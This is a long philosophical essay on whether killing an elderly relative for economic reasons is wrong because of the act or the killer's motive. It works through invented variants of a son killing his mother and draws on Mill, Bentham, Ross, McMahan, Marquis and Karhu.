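# Does the wrongness of killing lie in the act or in the motive? The case of an elderly relative killed for economic reasons

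## What do act, intention, motive and economic reason each mean?

Almost every moral tradition condemns killing an innocent person, but philosophers disagree about what makes it wrong, including whether the killer's motive matters. Some make an act-based judgement, which depends only on what the killer does to the victim, so killing for money and killing out of pity are the same wrong. Others make a motive-based judgement, in which the motive helps decide whether a killing is wrong or how wrong it is. Killings of old, dependent relatives test both views because the death can bring in money or end a heavy cost, often for the person giving the care.

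Suppose that two sons each kill their mother. The mothers are alike in age and health, and both die from a dose of sedative in their evening tea. One son, the heir, wants his inheritance early. The other, the carer, has looked after his mother for years, and the money for her care has run out. Many people will think worse of the heir, but it is not obvious whether he did something more wrong than the carer did, or whether the two sons did equally wrong things and the heir is only the worse man. "He did it for the money" fits both explanations, so we need to distinguish the terms before we can choose between the explanations.

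### Act and intention

An act is what a person does, and we usually describe it partly by its circumstances. Broad (1928), in *Analysis of Some Ethical Concepts*, noted that law and ethics classify acts mostly by their relation to the situation and very little by their intrinsic qualities. For example, handing an old woman a cup of tea can be nursing her or killing her, depending on what is in the cup and what it will do to her.

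An intention is what a person aims at in acting, whether as an end or as a means to it. In *Intention*, the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe ordered the descriptions of a single act so that each gives the intention in the act as the previous one describes it. The heir crushes tablets to drug the tea, drugs the tea to kill his mother, and kills her to get her money. Asking "Why?" at any step brings out the next. The carer's series is the same until the last step, so both sons intend to kill and differ only in their further aim.

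People also bring about things that they foresee but don't aim at. The heir may know that his sister will grieve, though her grief is no part of his plan. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, wanted the word "intention" to cover any consequence the agent foresaw as certain or probable, since people can't escape responsibility for a foreseen harm by saying they didn't want it. His point about responsibility is good, but his wider usage hides the distinction between what a person aims at and what they only foresee. We need a narrower word for what a person aims at to state the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing a death as a foreseen side effect can be permissible where intending the same death would not be.

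A narrow sense of intention is open to abuse, since a killer can always claim a more innocent aim. Anscombe imagined a man who pumps water he knows is poisoned, and who says he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job. She asked whether people can settle what their intentions are just by stating them. The heir would face the same question if he claimed that he had only wanted his mother to sleep.

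### Motive and character

A motive is the desire or consideration that moves someone to act, such as greed, fear of destitution or pity. John Stuart Mill distinguished it from intention in a footnote to *Utilitarianism*, replying to a critic, J. Llewellyn Davies. Davies had argued that a tyrant who pulls his enemy out of the sea only in order to torture him does not act rightly, because of his motive. Mill answered that the tyrant differs from an ordinary rescuer in what he does as well as in his motive, since his rescue is the first step of an atrocity. For Mill, an intention is "what the agent wills to do", and a motive is the feeling that makes him will it. But the tyrant's wish to torture could count as either, and a philosopher who can redescribe any troublesome motive as part of the act never has to admit that motives affect whether an act is right.

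Lawyers also disagree about what a motive is. *The Unity of Motive* (Güver, 2024), which challenges the usual legal doctrine that motive has no bearing on guilt, describes two rival accounts. In the first, a motive is an emotion or trait, such as jealousy or greed, that causes the intention. In the second, it is a further intention, beyond the criminal act, that supplies the reason for the act. "He killed from greed" fits the first account and "he killed to get the estate" fits the second. Güver argues that both phrases refer to a desire, since greed is a desire to amass possessions, just as compassion is a desire to end someone's suffering.

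Desires come in chains too, so we need a way to decide which one is the motive. The heir wants the money for a house, the house for comfort, and comfort for a happy life. Güver picks the "focal desire", the outermost desire that actually guides what the person does and whose satisfaction would complete it. For the heir, this is the desire for the estate. He no doubt wanted to be happy too, but hardly anyone would explain the killing that way. A motive and the last intention in a series therefore usually have the same content, so the heir and the carer differ in their final aims as well as their motives. The useful contrast is between the intention to kill, which they share, and the further aims and motives behind it.

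A person can have such a desire and never act on it. Güver uses the legal writer Cook's example of a rich disabled man's wife, who might have a motive to kill him but never intend to. Children who will inherit from a frail parent have no motive in this sense unless they want the parent to die for that reason, though a detective might call the inheritance itself a motive.

A person can also have several motives for one act, and Broad offered a way to sort them out. We keep fixed everything that counted against the act, remove its attractions one at a time, and ask whether the agent would still have chosen it. Suppose a son kills his mother, wanting both the inheritance and an end to her pain. If the inheritance alone would have been enough and pity alone would not, Broad counts the motive as unmixed, however sincere the pity is. If either would have been enough, or if it took both together,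 the motive is mixed. The test is hard to apply because it depends on what someone would have done in circumstances that never arose, which the son himself may not know.

Character is broader than act, intention or motive. A virtue or vice is a settled disposition to notice, feel, choose and act in certain ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) warns against ascribing a virtue to someone on the strength of one observed act, especially without knowing their reasons. The same applies to vices. One killing for money is strong evidence of a greedy character, but a man can kill from greed on one occasion when he would never have done so on any other.

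### Economic reasons

"Economic reason" covers at least three kinds of consideration. A killer may want financial gain, such as an inheritance or an insurance payment. He may want relief from a cost, such as a monthly care bill. Or he may kill for survival, because there is not enough for everyone to live on.

Ordinary language blurs these terms, as Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, showed with many examples in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He thought that no kind of motive was bad in itself and that people name a motive according to what they think of the act. If you kill a man's enemy for money, people call your motive lucre, but if you plough the man's field for money, they call it industry. Bentham insisted that the motive in both cases is pecuniary interest.

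Bentham's examples of self-preservation, by which he meant the desire to avoid any pain or loss, are closer to the carer's case. When someone lets a starving man die to save a halfpenny, everybody finds the motive abominable and calls it avarice or cruelty. When someone steals a loaf to end his hunger, people speak more gently of necessity. When a man in danger of drowning beats an innocent man off the plank they are both clinging to, Bentham thought most people would consider his motive neither good nor bad. He also described a parent who leaves a child to perish to save the trouble of looking after it, which is the case of the dependent relative with the generations reversed.

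Bentham put all of these except the last under one motive, and he conceded that self-preservation is often hard to tell from pecuniary interest, since there is no clear line between the pleasures of wealth and the pains of going without. He was right that gain and relief are hard to separate. An heir who watches care bills eat into an estate can describe his reason as getting money or as not losing the same sum. Survival need is easier to separate, because it depends on whether somebody will go without the means to live if nothing changes. The carer's reason is still ambiguous, because "The money for her care has run out" could mean that he and his mother will both go hungry, or that he will have to sell his car.

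### Three verdicts

Permissibility concerns whether an act may be done. In the standard scheme, which Sverdlik sets out in *Consequentialism, Moral Motivation and the Deontic Relevance of Motives*, every act is, all things considered, exactly one of obligatory, wrong (impermissible) or merely permissible. On Sverdlik's definition, motives bear on an act's category if two acts of the same type can fall into different categories because their motives differ.

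That definition does not solve the puzzle of the two sons, at least for anyone who thinks that both acted wrongly, because one son may still have acted more wrongly than the other. Breaking your mother's window and killing her are both wrong, but killing her is far more seriously wrong. Someone might well accept that a difference in motive alone can make one wrong act more serious than another, but deny that it can make a wrong act permissible. Broad suggested that when two similar acts have different motives, neither is more right than the other, although one may be much better.

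Blameworthiness is how far a person deserves blame for what they did. It can vary while the wrongness of the act stays the same. Suppose a nurse injects a patient from a vial that the pharmacy has mislabelled, and the patient dies. Broad would have called the injection "formally" right, because it suited the situation as the nurse reasonably saw it, and "materially" wrong, because it did not suit the actual situation. He held that people are not to blame for ignorance of fact that they could not have avoided. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore, whom Sverdlik discusses, explained that blameworthiness and wrongness can differ because a judgement about blame is about whether a further act, blaming the person, would be right.

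*Moral Dimensions* (Scanlon 2008) gives a more recent account of blame. As Lillehammer (2010) explains it in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, to find someone blameworthy is to judge that their reasons for acting reveal attitudes that damage their relations with other people, so that it makes sense to change one's own attitude towards them. We can therefore agree that the heir's sister has grounds to treat him differently once she learns why he did it, without settling whether motives affect wrongness.

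### Three families of theories

How much a motive can matter morally depends partly on which moral theory one accepts. Consequentialists hold that whether an act is right depends only on how good its results are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* treats Bentham, Mill and the other classical utilitarians as the model case. They judged results by total pleasure minus total pain, counting everyone's equally.

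Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would bring better results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) gives the stock example of a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one for his organs. Deontologists forbid the killing, although a simple form of consequentialism seems to require it.

Virtue ethicists start from good and bad character and the motives that express it. Some ask what a person of good character would do, while Michael Slote goes further and holds that an act's rightness depends entirely on the agent's actual motives.

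### Ruth and Daniel

The two sons in the puzzle differ in only one respect, while real cases differ in many. An invented family lets us change one thing at a time. Ruth is 84, depends on others for her daily care, is often in pain and has about five years to live. Her $300,000 estate pays for her care, which costs $60,000 a year, or $5,000 a month. She will leave $300,000 if she dies now, $180,000 if she dies in two years, and nothing if she lives all five. Her son Daniel knows these figures. He is her only heir, except in the case called Request, where her will leaves everything to her grandchildren.

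| Variant | What happens | What moves Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | He puts a fatal dose of sedative in Ruth's tea | He wants the estate |
| Need | He gives her the same dose | He has no other income and lives on the estate too, so it will run out early and leave both of them destitute |
| Mercy | He gives her the same dose | He wants to end her suffering |
| Request | Ruth asks to die so that the money goes to her grandchildren, and he gives her the same dose | He wants to do as she asks |
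| Pain Relief | He gives her a drug for her pain, foreseeing that it will shorten her life | He wants to ease the pain |
| Withheld Help | He finds her choking and does nothing | He wants the estate |
| Refused Treatment | Ruth, who is competent and well informed, refuses treatment that would keep her alive, and he gladly carries out her wish | He wants the estate |

Gain is the plain case. It has a victim who has not agreed to die, an intention to kill, a deliberate act and a mercenary motive, so we cannot tell from it alone which of these makes the killing wrong. Each of the other variants removes or replaces some of these features.

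In Need and Mercy, Daniel gives the same dose with the same intention to kill as in Gain, but for a different reason. Ruth is in the same pain in all three cases, so anyone who judges Mercy less harshly than Gain must be responding to Daniel's motive, not to her condition. In Need, the shortage threatens two people, so it might justify the killing as well as explain it. Request tests the effect of consent. It also makes the economic reason Ruth's instead of Daniel's, since she is thinking about money and he gets none of it.

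Pain Relief is best compared with Mercy. In both, Daniel wants Ruth's pain to stop and expects her to die sooner because of what he gives her, but only in Mercy is her death his means of stopping the pain. Withheld Help is best compared with Gain, since the motive and the death are the same in both. Withheld Help tests the doctrine of doing and allowing, the view that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing the same harm.

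In Refused Treatment, the motive is the same as in Gain, but Ruth makes the decision, and a son who loved her and did not hope to gain anything might do exactly what Daniel does. If Daniel's act is wrong here, his motive must be what makes it wrong.

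## What makes killing a person wrong, whatever the killer's reason?

In all three cases, Gain, Need and Mercy, Daniel gives Ruth the same dose of sedative, and she dies about five years early. To find out whether his reason matters, we first need to know how wrong the killing is apart from it. Most philosophers who try to explain this start from the victim, but they disagree about whether the killer wrongs her by depriving her of her future, overriding her will, or failing to respect her worth as a person. The choice between these accounts matters a great deal for Ruth, because she is 84 and has much less future to lose than most people.

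Ewin (1972) argued in *What Is Wrong with Killing People?* that the reason killing is wrong must have something to do with the victim, "not with his mother or maiden aunt", because it is just as wrong to kill somebody who has no friends, relatives or dependants. G. E. Moore had explained the wrongness of murder by the general insecurity it would cause, which would take up time that people could spend better. Ewin replied that a craze for tiddlywinks would take up their time too. Marquis (1989) argued in *Why Abortion is Immoral* that the effect on the killer can't be what makes killing immoral either. Killing may well brutalise him, but only by hardening him to something that is already hideously immoral.

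If the wrong of killing lay in how much other people would miss the victim, killing an old, dependent relative like Ruth might hardly be wrong at all. She may have outlived her friends, and her heir is the man who would kill her.

### The loss of a future

Marquis assumed that it is wrong to kill people like himself and his readers, and asked which feature of killing best explains why. His answer was that killing takes away the victim's future, meaning all the experiences, activities, projects and enjoyments she would otherwise have had, including some that she does not value yet but would have come to value. This explains why we count killing among the worst crimes, since it takes perhaps more from the victim than any other crime does. It also fits how people with cancer or AIDS see their approaching deaths, because what they mind is losing the time they would have had.

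Marquis claimed only that having a valuable future is enough to create a strong presumption against killing someone, not that the wrong increases with the loss. But if killing is worse than other crimes because it takes more from the victim, it seems that taking fifty years should be worse than taking five, and Ebert (2016), in *The Wrongness of Killing*, reads Marquis as assuming this. In *Killing and Equality*, McMahan (1995) called the general version the Harm-Based Account, on which the wrongness of killing varies with the harm to the victim, other things being equal. In this sense, one killing is more wrong than another if it would take more to justify it.

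Anna, an invented neighbour of Ruth's, is 39 and would live to 89, the age Ruth would also reach. Anna has fifty years to lose and Ruth has five. If every year is equally good, Daniel does a tenth as much harm by killing Ruth as he would by killing Anna, so on a pure harm account he does a tenth of the wrong. Ruth is also often in pain. If that makes each of her years worth half as much to her as one of Anna's, the figure falls to a twentieth.

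A more refined account of the harm doesn't help her. McMahan, in *Death, Killing, and War*, argues that how bad death is for someone depends on how much good life they would otherwise have had and how closely their mind at death is connected with the mind they would have had later. He calls this the Time-Relative Interest Account, and it builds on a thought experiment by Derek Parfit. Suppose surgeons transplant the two halves of a man's brain into two bodies. The man can't be identical with both of the people who wake up, and there is no reason to pick one, so Parfit concludes that he no longer exists. Yet before the operation it would have been rational for him to care about each of them as he cares about his own future. So our reason to care about our futures is psychological continuity, which comes in degrees.

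McMahan wanted to avoid the conclusion that the worst time to die is just after conception, when all of life lies ahead. He discounts a newborn's loss because a newborn has almost no plans, beliefs or memories to carry forward. As Millum (2015) describes in *Age and Death*, the badness of death therefore rises through childhood as these psychological connections form, then falls later as less life remains. On this account, Ruth's death is much less bad than a young adult's because she has much less life left. While her mind is intact, the discount changes little, since she is closely connected with the woman she will be at 86. If she had advanced dementia, the connection would be weaker and the harm smaller still.

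McMahan also listed other harms in killing. One is the violation of the victim's autonomy. Another is that death can make years of past effort pointless by preventing what they were for. Ruth might suffer these harms as much as Anna would. But if each woman suffers the same extra harm, measured in years of good life, it would have to be worth 400 years for Ruth's killing to be nine-tenths as wrong as Anna's (405 against 450). That is eight times the life Anna has left, and it is hard to see how a harm to one person could be that large.

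Some cases make the account look wrong even without a comparison. Ebert imagines killing somebody a minute before a bus would have run him over. The victim loses almost nothing, so on a pure harm account the killing would hardly be serious. Or suppose that someone's future holds nothing but pain, but she wants to live anyway. Killing her deprives her of nothing good. Marquis wrote that some people in nursing homes may lack valuable futures, "yet it may be wrong to kill them for other reasons". He did not say what the reasons were. Ebert objects that if killing such a person against her will is nearly as wrong as killing anybody else, the unnamed reason must matter about as much as the loss of a future, and Marquis then has two basic explanations instead of one. This gap is especially awkward here because the nursing-home resident closely resembles the elderly relative in our case.

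### The victim's will

The missing reason may be that the resident does not want to die. In *Analysing the Wrongness of Killing*, Di Nucci (2016) examined the simplest version of this idea, that a killing is wrong exactly when it goes against the victim's wishes. On this view, Ruth's age is irrelevant. If she wants to live just as Anna does, killing her is the same wrong as killing Anna, but if she agrees to die, killing her is not wrong.

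Di Nucci argued that the simple version is false, because attackers and enemy soldiers don't want to be killed either, and killing them is sometimes permissible. He then considered a weaker claim, that a killing can be wrong only if it goes against the victim's wishes. This escapes the counterexamples, but it isn't specific to killing, since the same could be said of interrupting someone. Di Nucci granted that the preference for staying alive is much stronger, but killing would still be the same kind of wrong as interrupting. He thought the future-based account did better here, since it at least identifies what a dead person has lost, though he doubted that it could work without some reference to the victim's wishes.

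It may not matter much that two wrongs have the same form, if one of them is vastly greater. But on the desire account, the size of the greater wrong depends on how strongly the victim wants to live, and some victims don't want it strongly. Marquis pointed out that we think it seriously wrong to kill people who are asleep, tired of life or even suicidal. Many old people say they have had enough without wanting anybody to kill them. Marquis also thought that the desire account reversed the explanation, since we want to live because we value the good things in life. If the desire came first, we could remove the misfortune of an early death just by changing what we want.

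People can also lose things that they do not want yet. In *Preferences, Death, and the Ethics of Killing*, McMahan gives the example of someone who has a child only to please a partner and then finds that being a parent matters more to them than anything else. However much they had reflected beforehand, they might not have formed this desire. Similarly, Ruth might be indifferent to the idea of a great-grandchild until she holds one.

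Appealing to a person's wishes can make age matter again. The utilitarian Peter Singer, whose view Millum describes, holds that killing a person is normally worse than killing another kind of being because persons have so many preferences about the future. Ruth, at 84, may have fewer of these preferences than Anna, who is 39 and has a career and small children. So Ruth's unwillingness to be killed protects her as fully as Anna's protects Anna only if we treat it as a veto, and not as one preference to weigh against others. But then we need to explain why Ruth has a veto, and the strength of her wishes cannot explain it.

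### The worth of the person

In *Killing and Equality*, McMahan described two soldiers who enter a village. One wantonly shoots Young, who is 20, and the other wantonly shoots Old, who is 90. The killings seem equally wrong, even if Old had only a few weeks or months to live. He reached the same judgment about a rich and a poor victim, and about a cheerful, gifted victim and a gloomy, duller one, although one victim in each pair has more to lose.

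These judgements support the equal wrongness thesis, the view that killing an innocent person is equally wrong whatever the victim's age, health or remaining years. According to the thesis, as McMahan (2008) set it out in *Challenges to Human Equality*, how wrong it is to kill a person does not depend on how much she would lose, or on whether she is virtuous, clever or likeable. Only facts that might make her liable to be killed or deserving of it, as an attacker might be, count. McMahan found the thesis deeply intuitive, though he added that his 2002 book on killing had only assumed it for the sake of argument.

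Karhu (2019) rejects the thesis in *Not All Killings Are Equally Wrong*, but first explains its limits. It applies only when the killings being compared have the same effects on other people, the killer and victim have the same relationship, and the death plays the same role in the killer's plan. So Daniel may still do something worse to his mother by killing her than a stranger would. The thesis implies only that killing her at 84 is no less wrong than killing her at 39 would have been.

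It also leaves room for age to matter in a forced choice. Suppose that a runaway train will kill hundreds of people unless we divert it onto one of two branch lines, and that Young is trapped on one and Old on the other. McMahan thought it plausible that we should send the train towards Old, who would lose less by dying. He explained that the size of the harm matters when killing an innocent person is permissible, but not when the killing is wrong all things considered. Many liberals would toss a coin instead.

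McMahan considered whether we might judge the two soldiers' acts equally wrong only because the men are equally vicious. To test this, he changed the case so that the soldier who kills Young enjoys it, while the one who kills Old does so with deep reluctance, only to escape his comrades' ridicule. The killer of Old is less wicked and does less harm, yet McMahan still found the acts equally wrong. This case is very close to that of our two sons, and his verdict directly supports an act-based judgement, although it is one philosopher's reaction and he presented it as such.

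Another suggestion is that both killings are so terrible that we overlook the difference between them. But if wrongness depended on harm, killing a man with a few weeks left would not be terrible. A third suggestion is that killing Young must be worse because we ought to save him if we could stop only one of the soldiers. McMahan replied that we stop wrongdoing mainly because of its results. If we could prevent either a terrorist bombing that would kill fifty people or a gas explosion that would kill fifty and injure a few more, it would be reasonable to prevent the gas explosion, even though only the bombing would be a crime.

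To explain the equality, McMahan distinguished the value of a life from the worth of the person who lives it. The value of Ruth's life is how good its contents are for her, and it falls as her pain increases and she has fewer years left. Her worth comes from being the kind of being who can think, feel and choose, and it does not fall. Killing her is wrong because it fails to respect that worth. Under McMahan's theory, the Two-Tiered Account, everyone above a certain threshold of mental capacity has equal worth, and all wrongful killings of them are equally wrong, other things being equal. Below the threshold, where most or all animals are, the wrongness varies with the harm.

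Respect has to replace harm in explaining why killing a person is wrong. If we added the two together, killing Young would be worse, since it would involve the same disrespect and a greater loss. McMahan admitted that he couldn't explain why respect replaces harm in killing but not in other injuries. For example, inflicting an hour of agony is worse than inflicting ten minutes of moderately severe pain, although both show disrespect.

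Ewin had already objected that a lack of respect is not enough to explain why killing is wrong, because spitting in someone's eye shows that too. McMahan can answer that killing, unlike spitting, irreversibly destroys the person who commands respect. His threshold is harder to defend, because children develop gradually, but on the Two-Tiered Account they pass from commanding no respect to commanding as much as anyone. If worth instead rises with ability, the jump shrinks, but then it is worse to kill clever people than dull ones. McMahan left this dilemma unresolved. Ebert objects to basing a person's worth on capacities that she has for only part of her life, since we want others to respect us for what we essentially are.

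Severe dementia could also take an elderly person such as Ruth below the threshold. The wrong of killing her would then depend again on the harm to her, which would be small. McMahan discusses a claim open to those who think that all human beings are equals, that people keep their moral status after losing the capacities that gave it to them. He finds this more plausible than an appeal to the person's genes. Without some such claim, respect would protect frail old people only while they kept those capacities.

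### Killing someone and making them unconscious

McMahan conceded that our intuitions about equality may break down when the victim has only a tiny amount of good life left, though he noted that the law still treats it as murder to kill a permanently unconscious patient for an organ a day or two before an inevitable death. Critics of the equal wrongness thesis have concentrated on such short remainders. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, whose 2007 argument Karhu sets out, showed that three plausible claims can't all be true:

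1. All killings of persons are equally wrong.
2. It is more wrong to make someone unconscious for a longer time than for a shorter time.
3. Taking a given amount of conscious life from someone by killing her is exactly as wrong as taking the same amount by making her unconscious.

Suppose a poisoner puts Ruth into a coma for her last five years and Anna into a coma for her last fifty. By the second claim, he wrongs Anna more. By the third, each coma is as wrong as the corresponding killing, so killing Anna must be worse than killing Ruth. That contradicts the first claim, which Lippert-Rasmussen gave up.

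Karhu agrees with the conclusion but thinks the argument is too quick. People who wake from a coma get their lives back, and dead people don't, so the third claim is plausible only for comas that last until death. But if we restrict the argument to such comas, the second claim is no longer obvious. Anyone who thinks the number of lost years is irrelevant to how wrong a killing is may well think it is also irrelevant to how wrong it is to permanently end someone's conscious life.

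Karhu therefore builds the argument from two other premises. The first is that killing someone is no more wrong than making her unconscious until she dies of another cause, if she loses the same amount of conscious life. If killing were worse, some extra feature would have to make it worse, and Karhu tests the candidates. One is that killing stops the body. Suppose a patient in a temporary coma will soon be on life support. If an attacker destroys the parts of her brain that support her mental life, her body dies if he does it before the machine is connected but keeps working if he does it afterwards. It is hard to believe that the earlier attack is worse. Another candidate is that killing ends the person's existence. But damage to one part of the brainstem can end consciousness for ever while leaving memories and character stored in the brain, whereas destroying the cortex wipes them out.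 Neither attack seems worse.

The second premise is that making someone unconscious for the last month of his life is no worse than doing so for a month in the middle. Suppose Calvin and Dylan will each live for 1,000 months. Calvin has lived 500 of them and Dylan 999. Someone slips Dylan a drug that knocks him out at once for a month, and slips Calvin a drug that will knock him out for his own last month. Each man loses his final month, so the two acts seem equally wrong. Suppose Calvin's twin, Caleb, is also slipped the drug that acts at once. Each twin loses one month and has decades of conscious life ahead, so drugging Caleb seems as wrong as drugging Calvin. It follows that drugging Dylan at the end of his life is as wrong as drugging Caleb in the middle of his.

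Together, the premises imply that killing someone with a month to live is as wrong as knocking someone out for a month in mid-life. The equal wrongness thesis implies that it is also as wrong as killing someone with fifty good years ahead. Killing the person with fifty years ahead would then be no worse than knocking someone out for a month. This is absurd, so Karhu concludes that the thesis is false.

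The result is less shocking with Ruth's figures. Killing her would be as wrong as putting a middle-aged adult into a coma for five years, which is dreadful but not as bad as killing Anna. Ruth's case therefore also counts against equality if we accept both premises.

Someone who believes in equal worth will probably reject the comparison between the twins. Calvin's drug ends his conscious life a month early, and if it were a slow poison that killed him a month early, we would call it a killing. Caleb, by contrast, wakes up. Karhu equates the two acts because Calvin's month is no greater a loss, but defenders of the respect account dispute that the size of the loss settles the matter. The philosopher Frances Kamm has given a different reason to think the last month is special, which is that everything is over for the person when it goes. Karhu answers that if the end were a harm in itself,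 some short happy lives would be bad overall, and nobody thinks that of a child who dies after two happy years. So the argument doesn't force a believer in equal worth to give up the thesis, but it does make the thesis harder to accept. He has to say that secretly removing the last month of an old man's conscious life is as wrong as murdering a 20-year-old, and far worse than removing a month when the old man was forty.

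Daniel Cohen and Morgan Luck defended equal wrongness by giving up Lippert-Rasmussen's second claim instead. They argued that the wrongness of making someone unconscious depends on the proportion of her remaining conscious life that she loses. They imagined newborn aliens of two species, one living for two years and the other for a thousand. A year's coma takes half of the short-lived alien's future and a thousandth of the other's, and it seems worse for the short-lived one. Killing always takes all of the victim's remaining conscious life, so on their view all killings are equally wrong, and killing Ruth is as wrong as killing Anna.

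Karhu replies by making the aliens older, so that the short-lived one is one year old and the long-lived one is 999. A coma lasting the final year now takes all the time either has left, so the two acts are equally wrong on Cohen and Luck's principle, although one victim loses half of its conscious life and the other a thousandth. Karhu suggests measuring the loss against the victim's total conscious life. If we apply this to killing, Ruth loses 5 years out of 89, or about 6 percent, and Anna loses 50 out of 89, or about 56 percent, so Ruth's loss is again roughly a tenth of Anna's. This measure also counts the years already lived. A five-year-old with five years to live would lose half of her life, so killing her would be far worse than killing Ruth, though both would lose the same number of years.

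Soto (2013), in *Killing, wrongness, and equality*, goes further and argues that whether it is *permissible* to kill an innocent person who threatens nobody can depend on that person's age. This is a natural next step, because if the objection to killing Ruth is weaker than the objection to killing Anna, some benefit might outweigh the first objection and not the second. The Federal Constitutional Court of Germany faced a similar question in 2006, when it ruled against a law that would have let the state shoot down hijacked planes whose passengers were almost certainly about to die anyway. The court held that human life has the same constitutional protection however long it will last.

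Karhu gives a strong argument against the view that killing someone with very little life left is exactly as wrong as any other killing. The argument is less convincing as a reason to think that killing Ruth is a minor wrong, because that conclusion also assumes that ending a person for good only takes away some of her time. Many people would prefer a compromise in which every killing is gravely wrong and the loss of more years makes it somewhat worse. But this compromise also requires rejecting one of Karhu's premises, because together they set no fixed minimum for how wrong it is to kill someone with a month to live.

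### The same dose for three reasons

None of these accounts depends on Daniel's reason. Ruth loses five years, dies against her will, or is denied respect for her worth, whether he wants the estate, fears destitution or pities her. So the core of the wrong is the same in Gain, Need and Mercy, as long as the facts about Ruth are the same. This can conflict with our sympathies. Suppose Ruth were in such pain that her remaining years held nothing good for her. On the harm account, the killing would then be less wrong in both Mercy and Gain, and by the same amount, even if in Gain Daniel never considered her pain.

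The facts about Ruth differ slightly in Need. If Daniel's own living costs are $40,000 a year on top of her $60,000 for care, the estate lasts three years instead of five, and she faces two years of destitution. Those years would be worse for her, so she has less to lose by dying now. But she has less to lose because of the shortage, not because Daniel fears it. A son who killed her out of greed in the same shortage would harm her just as much.

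McMahan thought that the wrongness of a killing depends on more than what happens to the victim. He allowed that it may also depend on the side effects, and on whether the killer causes the death or allows it, intends it or merely foresees it, and creates a new threat or redirects an existing one. A special relationship between killer and victim may matter too. The victim's guilt or consent can cancel much of the objection, and a painful method adds a separate wrong to that of causing the death. Most of these factors are the same in our three cases, since Daniel always makes his mother's tea and means it to kill her. The side effects differ, because in Need her death also saves him from destitution.

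McMahan's list does not include motive, although he called the list suggestive and not exhaustive. Ewin came closer to including it. On his view, whether a killing is murder depends partly on the killer's intentions and state of mind, and not on how things turn out. If a man kills a child who would have grown up to be another Hitler, it is irrelevant that he spared the world a tyrant, but his intention to do so is relevant and makes us hesitate to call him a murderer. Sparing the world a tyrant was his further aim beyond the death, just as getting the estate is Daniel's in Gain.

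## Does the motive decide whether a killing is wrong, or only how we judge the killer?

Ewin thought that we would hesitate to call the man who killed a future Hitler a murderer. The killer's aim may make the killing less wrong, or it may only make him less wicked. Right acts done from bad motives help us tell which. If a bad motive can't make a right act wrong, then greed is probably not what makes the killing in Gain wrong.

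### The right thing for the wrong reason

Mill thought that someone who saves a drowning person does what is morally right, whether he acts from duty or hopes for a reward, and that someone who betrays a trusting friend does wrong, even if he does it to help another friend to whom he owes more. He wrote that the motive "has nothing to do with the morality of the action", although it has much to do with the worth of the person. Bentham held a similar view about punishment: a man who commits a cruel act for the sake of his father or son deserves as much punishment as one who commits it for his own sake. If they are right, Daniel's pity does nothing to justify the killing in Mercy, and his greed is not part of why the killing in Gain is wrong.

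Mill did not explain clearly why motives should be irrelevant. In *Consequentialism, Moral Motivation and the Deontic Relevance of Motives*, Sverdlik tentatively suggests that Mill had this argument in mind. A utilitarian judges an act only by its consequences, and a motive is a cause of the act, so the motive is already in the past when the person acts. Two people who pull a drowning man out of a river both save his life, however different their reasons.

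Only a consequentialist could accept this argument, but the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross, who rejected consequentialism, reached the same conclusion. In *The General Nature of What Is Right*, one of his Gifford Lectures, Ross considered a man who pays a debt only to avoid a lawsuit, and another who pays in the hope of tempting his creditor into reckless speculation. Ross thought that both men had done their duty by paying, though it is natural to say that neither had done what he ought. He thought their payments were morally worthless, because the moral worth of doing one's duty depends mainly on the motive.

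Ross's main reason was that people can choose their acts but not their motives. To act from pity, someone has to believe that the act will relieve suffering and want to relieve it, and nobody can produce a belief or a desire on demand. We can cultivate better motives over the years, and Ross counted this among our most important duties. But a duty applies here and now, so it can only be a duty to do an act, not to have a motive. Daniel can choose not to put the sedative in his mother's tea, even if he can't make himself love her at that moment.

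Ross also argued that the idea of a duty to act from a certain motive fails for the best motive, the sense of duty. Suppose that Daniel's duty is to look after Ruth from a sense of duty. To act from that motive, he must think, "It is my duty to look after her." But on this view that thought is false, since the motive is part of his duty. If we correct the thought, the corrected version ends in the same mistake, and so on forever. So anyone who acts from a sense of duty must think that some act is a duty whatever the motive. Ross added that it would be odd to have a duty to act from lesser motives but never from the best one.

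He also appealed to experience. When we try to work out what to do, we look at whom we would help or hurt and what we have promised. We may also examine our motives, but only to avoid fooling ourselves. In Refused Treatment, for example, Daniel should ask himself whether he heard his mother refuse because he wanted to hear it. Once he is sure that she did refuse, his gladness does not help him decide what to do next.

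The argument about choice has a gap, because Daniel can choose whether to act on his motives even though he can't choose the motives themselves. Ross considered someone who wants to help one person and injure another. He said this person should do the helpful act because it will help, not because he will be acting from love. This is a good answer when the person has a decent motive as well as a bad one, but it doesn't settle what to say about someone who has only a bad motive and must either act on it or do nothing.

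Immanuel Kant had drawn a similar line in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). In his example, a shopkeeper charges an inexperienced customer the same price as everybody else because a reputation for honesty is good for business. He acts as duty requires but not from duty, so his act has no moral worth. Kant objected that such motives lead to right acts only by luck and will often lead to wrong ones; the shopkeeper would presumably cheat the customer if that were more profitable.

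Since only right acts can have moral worth in Kant's sense, his distinction does not explain what makes a wrong act wrong. But his test of permissibility applies to a person's maxim, the principle on which he acts, and a maxim often includes a purpose. "I will kill my mother to get her money" and "I will kill my mother to end her pain" are different maxims. This is one reason Kant's followers disagree about motives.

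### Jack and Jill

The American philosopher James Rachels defended a view like Mill's in a dispute about euthanasia. In 1975 he had argued that killing a patient is no worse in itself than letting the patient die, and that the medical profession was wrong to forbid only killing. Sullivan replied in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* that Rachels had misunderstood the traditional ban, which covers every intentional killing, whether by act or by omission. According to Sullivan, we should ask of a doctor's conduct, "Is the intention deadly?", and if it is, the conduct is wrong.

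Rachels answered that intentions bear on a person's character and not on whether the act is right. *Euthanasia Arguments* (Moreland, 2009) retells his example of two grandchildren. Jack visits his sick and lonely grandmother, wanting only to cheer her up. Jill also spends an afternoon cheering her up, but does it to get into her grandmother's will. Rachels thought they did the same thing, and that we should praise Jack and judge Jill harshly only because his character is good and hers is faulty.

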